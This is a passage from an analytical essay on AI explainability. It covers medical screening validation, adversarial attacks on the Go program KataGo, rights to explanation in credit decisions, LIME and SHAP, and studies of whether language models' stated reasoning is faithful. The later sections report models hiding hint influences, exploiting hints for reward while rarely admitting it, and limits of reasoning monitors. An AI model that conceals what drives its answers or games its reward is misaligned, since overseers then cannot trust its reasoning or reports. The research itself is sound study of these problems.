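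### What clinicians and patients need to know

Holm's own argument for explanations rests on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together. In an example he takes from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her the system is accurate, but not why this treatment is likely to work better than a less drastic one. Holm thinks validation isn't enough in such a case, although he allows that it may be enough for medical decisions that don't require this kind of deliberation.

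He also argues that no output can settle a treatment decision alone, because the decision depends on the patient's values. One patient may refuse a treatment that would prevent her from doing something she loves, while another may not mind. This is consistent with expected utility theory, in which choosing a treatment requires utilities as well as probabilities. It supports giving the patient separate probabilities for each treatment's outcomes, including the chance that a smaller operation would be enough. She can combine these probabilities with her own values without knowing how the network produced them, provided someone has tested the probabilities as estimates of each treatment's effects. A bare recommendation is worse because it already includes someone else's judgement of how much keeping a breast matters compared with a small reduction in risk.

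In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) rejects a strict requirement for explanations. He defends using opaque tools that have passed rigorous performance tests, at least when the tools are lower-risk. On his account, the public can demand reasons for allowing a tool, and regulators can supply them by checking its safety and accuracy.

Buijsman agrees with the Validation View that better outcomes are what matter, but objects that people often use accurate systems badly. In one experiment he cites, participants had to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help, but only 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answers when the system disagreed. Other people rely on a system too much. Among 181 professional recruiters,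 those with an 85 per cent accurate assistant made worse assessments than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

Buijsman reports that showing users which inputs most affected a system's answer has brought little or no improvement, although explanations that made it easier to check a particular answer reduced over-reliance in a few studies. He recommends giving opaque systems tasks that leave the final decision explainable. For example, a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can suggest which tests to run next, and the doctor can then use the results to explain her diagnosis.

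Much of Buijsman's criticism doesn't apply to MASAI, because the trial measured what radiologists and the network achieved together. If radiologists ignored good advice or trusted bad advice, the effects are already in the results. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better outcomes despite such problems, there is no outcome-based objection to it. But the trial doesn't establish that radiologists will remain as careful after years of working with the network.

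### Patients whom the average leaves out

A good average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a triage system lowers the death rate from 10 to 9 per cent among 99 per cent of patients and raises it from 5 to 20 per cent among the remaining 1 per cent. The overall death rate falls from 9.95 to 9.11 per cent. If the hospital has to use the system for everyone or no one, it should use the system for everyone. If it can identify the small group, it should exclude them, which lowers the overall rate further, to 8.96 per cent.

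Knowing about the group therefore saves 1.5 lives per 1,000 patients in this example. An explanation that revealed the group would be worth that much, minus the resources needed to produce it. The Validation View can allow for this without making explanation a condition of using a system.

MASAI provides some reassurance about the groups its researchers examined. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI across age groups and levels of breast density, though not for in situ cancers. Dense tissue makes tumours harder to see, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without. These comparisons can only cover characteristics that someone has recorded and thought to compare.

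Two readers with the same accuracy may find cancers in different women. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared a network with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish scans. The study set the network to clear the same share of healthy women as the radiologists did. Of 2,033 cancers, the network found 1,273 and the radiologists 1,291. But the network found more of the cancers that screening had missed at the time (117, against 39 for the first radiologists) and fewer of those that screening had caught. Part of this difference arises because the radiologists' own decisions helped determine which cancers counted as caught. Even so, replacing the first radiologist with the network would leave the number of cancers found almost unchanged, while some women would gain an early diagnosis and others would lose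 one.

### Changed conditions

Validation is also specific to the conditions of the test. In MASAI, all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists in one unit read them with one version of the network. A new scanner, a software update or a less experienced team could change the results.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how much conditions can matter. Radiologists read 758 scans, half of which showed cancer, with support from a network calibrated for ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 per cent of scans do. With the network's support, sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 per cent, whereas in MASAI it was higher with AI. Specificity rose from 67 to 86 per cent. The radiologists missed 23 more cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms, so the network's support made the results worse if missing a cancer is more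 than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which most people would say it is. The study doesn't undermine MASAI, because no screening programme sees such a high proportion of cancers, but it is a warning against moving a validated system to a clinic with very different patients.

### An opponent that looks for the weakness

In medicine, conditions usually change without anyone trying to defeat the system, but the board game Go shows what can happen when someone does try. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far better than any human. Few learned systems have a stronger record of average success.

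In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe training a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it had learned little about playing Go well in general, and human amateurs could beat it easily.

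Its most successful method is to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it can't be saved, and the capture decides the game. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

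Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's mistake had almost no effect on its average result. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin didn't hurt its performance in training. An opponent who knows KataGo's weakness will make these rare positions common, so an expected utility calculation based on KataGo's past games would use the wrong probabilities.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One repeatedly trained KataGo against new adversaries, and the other replaced its usual network with a transformer. Some defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three versions in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of games.

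These results are a problem for both sides of the debate about explanations. KataGo's success against ordinary opponents was poor evidence that it would beat a determined one, so anyone deciding whether to deploy a system has to consider who might want it to fail. But people could see exactly how KataGo lost, describe the pattern and train against it, and new adversaries still won. Breast screening is unlikely to face an adversary of this kind, so Transpara's average results remain a good guide to how it will perform in ordinary use. Average results would be a much poorer guide for a system that checks insurance claims, because a fraudster can keep trying until a false claim gets through.

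## A refused credit application and the reasons a person is owed

Someone whom an automated system has wrongly refused needs to know how it decides in order to get the mistake corrected, but a fraudster can use much the same knowledge to cheat it. In breast screening, results averaged over thousands of women could justify relying on a network that nobody can explain, but an average is less of an answer to someone whom a lender has just turned down. She may ask why the lender refused her, whether it was right to, and what would get her accepted next time. Answering one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

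### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes the dispute that followed.

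The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant, purely automated decision about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data counted equally towards it. It went to court, claiming that it didn't have to tell her more because of a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court ruled that she had not been told enough to understand the score. Dun & Bradstreet still gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, said it was satisfied.

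CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court. The court noticed that the information she had received indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court's expert proposed that the company disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law requires this much disclosure, and whether the answer changes if some of the information is a trade secret.

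In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had already rejected the defence that a scoring company only supplies a number and leaves the decision to its client. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that automated scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. The judgment did not determine how much the agency must then explain.

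In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can respond to the decision and contest it. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be intelligible enough, and a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain any difference between the assessment it had shown CK and the one the operator used.

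A company also cannot withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

These rules work well when a company keeps its reasons secret, but they are harder to apply when the system is opaque, because a company that uses a large network may not know of any principles it could state to a judge, let alone to a customer. It can still rerun the network with different data and report what would have changed the result, so the Court's suggestion about different data may be the most useful part of the judgment for opaque systems.

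### The AI Act and the American rule

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, if the Act lists the system's use as high-risk. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on that list. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

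The start date of this right is hard to determine. Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III will not apply to the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt includes creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses.

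Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment did not postpone it directly. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could argue that, until December 2027, it has no high-risk system and so owes no explanation under Article 86. That argument might fail, since Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, but for now a refused applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

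In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age counted against her.

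The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders cannot justify failing to give specific and accurate reasons by saying their algorithms are too complex to understand. The Bureau can withdraw the circular, which is only guidance, but the duty to give such reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

American lenders must give applicants the reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. But an applicant may learn that "income" counted against her without learning how much more she would need to earn. The explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested would give her that figure. American and EU law both require an account of how the decision was actually made, so a lender cannot satisfy either with a good reason it thought of afterwards.

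### How LIME and SHAP build an explanation

A lender that can't find its network's reasons by inspection can use another program to produce what is called a post hoc explanation. The two best-known methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Both can work without access to the network's internals, by feeding it altered applications, recording its outputs, and fitting a simpler model to them.

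Suppose a network has learned, though nobody knows it, to score applicants by the formula

$$s=100-200\cdot\frac{d}{x}$$

where $d$ is a person's debt and $x$ is her annual income, both in thousands of euros. The lender accepts scores of 60 or more, so in effect it accepts anyone whose debt is at most a fifth of her income. An applicant who earns €20,000 and owes €5,000 scores 50, and the lender refuses her.

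LIME generates many imaginary applicants similar to her and records the network's score for each. It then finds the linear formula that best fits those scores, giving most weight to the applicants who resemble her most. If they all resemble her very closely, the result is approximately

$$s\approx 50+2.5\,(x-20)-10\,(d-5)$$

Each extra €1,000 of income appears to add 2.5 points, and each €1,000 of debt repaid appears to add 10. The applicant is 10 points short. If these figures are right, she could make up the difference by repaying €1,000 or earning €4,000 more.

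The advice about debt is right, because the network gives her a score of exactly 60 if she owes €4,000. But the advice about income is wrong, because at €24,000 she would score only 58.3 and the lender would refuse her again. She needs €25,000, because in the network each further €1,000 of income adds less to her score than the one before, while the linear formula counts every €1,000 equally.

The formula is less accurate for people who are less like her. It gives 65 points to someone who earns €40,000 and owes €8,500, but the network gives him 57.5, so the formula would accept an applicant whom the lender refuses. It gives someone who earns €60,000 and owes €5,000 a score of 150 on a scale that ends at 100. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, explain that this happens because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. The explanation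 therefore changes from one applicant to the next. Someone who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000 also scores 50, but for this applicant LIME would report only 1.25 points per €1,000 of income and 5 per €1,000 of debt.

LIME's formulas are meant to be local, so it is unfair to fault them for errors far from the applicant. But somebody has to decide how similar the imaginary applicants should be, and that choice affects the result. If LIME weighted incomes of €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000 equally, with the same debt, the formula would give about 3.3 points per €1,000 of income instead of 2.5.

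SHAP explains why an applicant's score differs from a comparison score. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Suppose the comparison is with someone who earns €40,000, owes €4,000 and scores 80. SHAP replaces that person's details with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how the score changes. Because the effect of each replacement can depend on the order, SHAP averages each detail's effect over all possible orders.

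| Order of replacement | Points lost through income | Points lost through debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 20 | 10 |
| Debt, then income | 25 | 5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 7.5 |

In general, if there are $n$ factors, the contribution of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big(\text{score just after replacing } i-\text{score just before}\big)$$

The contributions always add up to the whole difference, here 30 points. With 20 factors there are over a million combinations of replaced and unreplaced details, so programs usually estimate the averages. They also normally use many comparison applicants instead of one.

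SHAP attributes three quarters of this applicant's shortfall to income, but repaying €1,000 is probably the easiest way for her to get the loan. Both can be true because SHAP divides up the difference between her score and someone else's, rather than finding the smallest change that would get her accepted. The division also depends on who she is compared with. If that person earned €25,000, owed €1,000 and scored 92, debt would account for 36 of the 42 points between them.

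American lenders have a similar choice under the commentary on Regulation B, which lets them select reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Two lenders with identical scoring systems could therefore give the same person different principal reasons, and both would comply with the rule.

If the lender had run its network with other figures, it would have found that an income of €25,000 or a debt of €4,000 was enough for approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such "counterfactual explanations" in 2017. They are true of the network however it works internally, but they don't show why its limit is where it is. If a network has hundreds of inputs, very many changes to them would reverse a refusal, and the lender could choose to report an unhelpful one.

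### Justifying a decision that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are designed for the wrong task. In their view, an explanation should give the motivating reason that led to a decision, and a justification should give a normative reason in its favour. LIME and SHAP fit a formula to a network's outputs afterwards, so the formula was never the motivating reason for anything the network did. They add that the formula isn't a reliable source of normative reasons either, because fitting it is a technical exercise that doesn't track what ought to count. They propose giving up the search for motivating reasons in complex models and asking people to provide normative ones. They still favour simple, readable models where these are practical.

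They compare this to an American appeals court. The appeals judge usually accepts the facts that the trial judge found and asks whether the stated reasons are legally sound. She doesn't try to find out what moved the trial judge, who may not know either. Similarly, a patient whom an algorithm places low in the queue for a kidney should hear reasons that concern medical need, likely benefit and fairness. If the algorithm placed 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 healthy black patients in their twenties, that order would be very hard to justify, even if someone could explain exactly how the algorithm produced it.

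Babic and colleagues conclude that a reliable and justifiable system can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. They want people to have a right to justification instead of a right to explanation, explicitly including in loan decisions.

The American example of the old car supports them in one respect. An applicant who learns that her car's age led to the refusal knows the motivating reason, but not whether it was a good one. However, a lender's calculation doesn't automatically justify the refusal to the applicant. Suppose a lender gains €100 from a loan that is repaid and loses €900 from one that isn't. It maximises its expected profit by lending only when the chance of repayment is above 90 per cent. At 88 per cent it would lose €20 per loan on average, so it does better to refuse, although 88 of every 100 people it refuses at that level would have repaid.

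The lender's calculation leaves out the harm that refusal does to those 88 people. Babic and colleagues ask for an acceptable ethical justification of how a system distributes benefits and harms, so their standard requires someone to consider that harm. They don't settle how to balance competing moral theories, so a company could choose whichever theory supports the decision it has already made.

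Motives can also matter to whether a decision is acceptable. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals judge would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Discrimination is a more common example. Suppose a network refuses credit to a woman with unpaid debts because of her ethnic origin. The debts are a normative reason for refusing her, but the lender has still wronged her if it would have accepted someone of a different origin with the same debts. A justification that mentioned only the debts would hide what was wrong with the decision.

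A defender of justification can answer that an audit would catch such discrimination. Suppose a lender tells some refused applicants that they need an income of €24,000, and others that they need €30,000. Either limit may be reasonable, so no single letter reveals a problem, but comparing many letters would show whether one ethnic group usually gets the higher limit. Looking inside the network might be less informative. Even if we found that it used an applicant's postcode, we wouldn't know whether the postcode stood for the value of her house or for her ethnic origin.

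A stronger version of this view holds that once a system is justifiable, transparency adds nothing of value, even for people who want to challenge its decisions. They should argue that a decision is wrong, and how the network reached it is irrelevant to that argument. This view is convincing for a regulator with access to thousands of files, but less so for an applicant who has only her own refusal letter.

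### What a refused person can do with an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases such a right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily avoid. They need to know the rules beforehand so they can plan, and how the rules applied to them so they can hold anyone to account. She therefore argues for both causal and normative explanations.

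A causal explanation is most clearly useful when the decision is based on a mistake. Suppose the applicant with a recorded debt of €5,000 owes only €2,000, because her bank failed to report a repayment. With the right figure she would score 80. She may accept that lenders should refuse people whose debts are too large for their income, so a justification of that policy doesn't help her. She needs to know that the network used a debt of €5,000 and that this figure caused the refusal.

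The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that people have a separate right to access their data, which lets them check it for errors. But a file may contain hundreds of entries, and an explanation shows which ones are worth checking. In CK's case, the information from Dun & Bradstreet conflicted with the refusal, which even a sound general argument for credit scoring would not have revealed.

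Planning is a harder case. If a loan officer reviews the network's recommendation and overrules it when there is no good reason to refuse, an applicant can plan by meeting any reasonable lender's standards. She doesn't need to know the network's peculiarities, because the officer will correct for them. But the GDPR right concerns decisions the network makes alone, where the applicant has to meet the limit it applies, even if a sensible officer would have set a different one.

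Explanations can also make a lender's predictions less accurate. If people learn that a network favours applicants who fill in the form on an expensive phone, they can borrow one without becoming any more likely to repay. As its predictions get worse, the lender may charge honest borrowers more. Paying off a debt, however, does make someone a safer borrower. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for factors that people can improve only by becoming better risks. If a lender refuses to disclose a factor because applicants could easily fake it, that is a reason to doubt whether the factor belongs in the model.

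### Are people any easier to explain?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Human decision-makers often don't know what influenced them, and nobody demands a description of a loan officer's brain. People accept explanations in terms of what she believed and wanted, and Zerilli and his co-authors think explanations of algorithms should take a similar form.

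Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* develops this into a defence of post hoc methods. Zerilli puts human beings in the same class as the most complex neural networks, since nobody can follow how the parts of either together produce a decision. He draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person can often predict a chess computer's next move, for example, by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli argues that an explanation of roughly this form is often enough for judging whether a decision is justified, if it also lets people track the system's behaviour.

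Babic and colleagues also think that human minds are much like black boxes, but they conclude that people should stop relying on post hoc explanations. Zerilli's condition about tracking explains much of the disagreement. In the loan example, LIME's formula tracks the network only for people very similar to the first applicant, and fails for the man who earns €40,000 and owes €8,500. By Zerilli's test, the formula would be a poor explanation of how the lender treats applicants in general.

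A loan officer's stated reason can meet this test even if it leaves out much of what influenced her. If she tells one applicant that she refused him because his debts exceed a fifth of his income, the next applicant can ask her to apply the same limit, and her manager can ask why if she doesn't. Her statement commits her to a policy, which a fitted formula does only if the lender agrees to follow it. Language models can also state reasons in words, but we need further evidence that those reasons describe or constrain what the models do.

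Scale is another reason for treating loan officers and credit scores differently. If five loan officers each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse the same good applicant only once in 100,000 cases. If five lenders all rely on a single score with the same error rate, all five will refuse one good applicant in ten. Human mistakes are not fully independent, since people share prejudices, but an applicant wrongly refused by one officer usually has a better chance of being accepted elsewhere than one wrongly refused because of a score that every lender uses.

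Zerilli and his co-authors are right that demanding a complete account of a network's workings would be excessive, and the Court of Justice did not demand one. But a fair standard can require different things from people and machines, because they can supply different evidence. A loan officer can answer questions about her reasons and reconsider. She can't reliably say what she would have decided if the applicant had lived in another district, because she can't judge the application again without being influenced by her first decision. A lender can change the postcode and rerun the network within seconds, so it has little excuse for not telling a refused applicant the result.

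## Language models that state their own reasons

A lender can't ask a scoring network why it refused someone, but it could ask a language model. The model would produce a fluent explanation much like a loan officer's. That explanation might describe what led to the refusal, or it might only resemble what people usually write when they explain one.

A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for what comes next. Reasons it gives after a decision may be accurate, but they can't have caused the decision. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before answering. This reasoning can be part of the cause, because the answer is computed from text that includes it. Researchers can test whether it is by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether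 the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, in which the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with part of its computation. Claude gave the sum of 36 and 59 as 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

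The researchers had used circuit tracing to look for the method inside the model. In circuit tracing, researchers identify patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and follow how these patterns affect one another and the output. They can then test the result by changing a pattern. For example, when Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers suppressed the pattern for that word, and the line ended with "habit" instead.

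For the sum, Anthropic's researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the total and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, with no carrying needed. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. Training could therefore produce an explanation that has little to do with the method the model uses.

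The school method is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, and anyone can check it. In the terms used for the credit decisions, it is a sound normative reason but a false account of the model's motivating reason. The false account doesn't matter to someone who only wants the sum, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry will answer 85, while a system that combines an estimate with a last digit will go wrong when the estimate is too far off, whether or not there is anything to carry.

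The evidence is limited. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model could have done something like carrying in the part nobody traced. It also takes a person several hours to understand the traced computation for a prompt of a few dozen words. Claude's explanations are sometimes right. When it wrote out its reasoning for the square root of 0.64, the researchers also found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. But when it was asked for the cosine of a large number and the user had suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that led there.

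### The hint test

Researchers have an easier way to catch a model working backwards, which needs only its text. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. This method works like the lender's experiment with the postcode, but also compares the result with what the model wrote.

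Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before the improvement stopped. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

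Young then ran a similar test with 498 questions on twelve models whose weights are publicly available. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting the few cases where the "hint" was only the order of the options. Two methods of judging the reasoning gave the following rates.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search backed by three models |
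|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The first method used a keyword search to accept any reasoning that contained certain phrases, and passed only the remaining cases to the three models. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor but argues for the same answer on other grounds can therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The second test is closer to what we want from an account of a cause, but it relies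 on another opaque system's judgement.

By that stricter standard, the twelve models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Such rates can be used to compare models or hints under one procedure, but they don't give the probability that a model's next stated reason will be true.

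Random changes in answers can also lower the measured rates of acknowledgement. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11 per cent of answers. If a model changed 6 per cent of its answers just because it was asked twice, and a third of those changes happened to match the hint, then 2 per cent of all answers would be wrongly counted as influenced by the hint. In those cases, nearly a fifth of the ones counted, the model would have had no influence to acknowledge. Young used the least random setting available, which should keep such changes rare.

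Many users see only a model's final answer, which leaves out more than its reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 influenced answers by where certain keywords appeared. In 55.4 per cent of cases only the reasoning mentioned the hint, in 32.4 per cent both the reasoning and the answer did, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. When the answer didn't mention the hint, the reasoning did 82 per cent of the time. Leaving out the hint is not quite the same as giving a false account. Young's prompts, for instance, told models to select one option and didn't ask them to justify it. But a bank that kept only its model's final answers would lose the better evidence of what influenced them.

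In monitoring, a person or another program reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. This can help even when the reasoning is incomplete. If the reasoning revealed a bad motive only a quarter of the time, and the model acted on that motive in ten unrelated cases, a monitor who read all ten would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That calculation fails if the omissions are systematic, so that the reasoning never reveals the motives that matter most. In September 2026 OpenAI reported, in a model card quoted by the news site The Stack, that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

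### When a good reason isn't the cause

In the hint test, the suggested answer is wrong, so any argument a model writes for it must contain a mistake, which an expert could find without knowing about the hint. But many decisions have no single right answer, and the argument a model gives for one of these in place of its real reason can be free of mistakes.

A refusal letter can give a good normative reason and still hide the cause, as with the indebted woman whom a network refused a loan because of her ethnic origin. Suppose a lender's language model accepts 80 of every 100 applicants from one district and 40 of every 100 from another, though the applicants are otherwise alike, and every refusal letter cites debts. If the model had treated the second district like the first, 40 of the 60 people it refused there would have received loans. Their district made the difference, and better-written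 letters would make this harder to suspect.

A lender that uses a language model has to test the model's written explanation of a decision against its other decisions because, unlike figures from LIME or SHAP, the explanation is not fitted to the model's outputs.

Designers can sometimes make the stated reason the cause of a decision. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into a short computer program, and running the program gives the answer. A lender could similarly have its model extract an applicant's debt and income from her bank statements, then apply a published formula to decide. The formula would then be the true reason for the decision, although the model might still misread a bank statement for reasons nobody could explain. The method works only where someone can write the decision as a program, which is possible for a loan but hard for judging which of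 two grant proposals is more original.

### Reports of decision weights

The hint test measures what models mention without being asked. They might do better if asked directly about a particular influence. Testing this requires knowing the true answer, which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ensured in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models new preferences.

They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. One chose between flats, another between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher score

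$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of an attribute and $o_i$ is how much of it the option has, on a common scale. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

Random weights separate motivating reasons from normative ones. A character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model that reported sensible-sounding reasons would often be wrong. The researchers used a fresh set of choices to estimate the weights the models had actually learned. They then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, in separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices and infer the answer.

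| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had trained, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

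For the third row, the researchers trained each model on reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't just repeat reports it had seen. The last row matters more for ordinary use because it concerns preferences the models already had.

These are real successes, but correlations of 0.54 and 0.74 mean that the reports account for about 29 and 55 per cent of the variation in the actual weights. When options are close, small errors in the reported weights can lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose a model gives natural light a weight of 60 and quiet a weight of 40. One flat scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. The model picks the second flat, by 66 to 62. If it reported weights of 70 and 30, anyone relying on the report would expect it to pick the first, by 69 to 62.

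People are not reliably better at explaining their own choices. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues could find for people was about 0.80, and other research has been less favorable. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position, which is very similar to a model failing a hint test by not mentioning the hint that influenced its answer.

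It is unclear how the models produce their reports. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on choices might instead have created a separate tendency to describe matching weights, unconnected to how the models choose. This wouldn't matter to a user as long as the reports matched the choices. But if the two are separate, later training could change the choices without changing the reports, making the reports inaccurate. A firm that relied on the reports would have to compare them with choices again after every update, which it can do only for influences it can measure. For other influences, Plunkett and colleagues suggest treating self-reports as hypotheses for researchers to investigate.

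### Stated chances and decisions

A chooser's reasons include beliefs as well as preferences. A model that turns down a task might explain that it would probably have failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut examined whether models' decisions fit such statements. They offered models contracts to write short computer programs. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, along with the results of those it had accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them.

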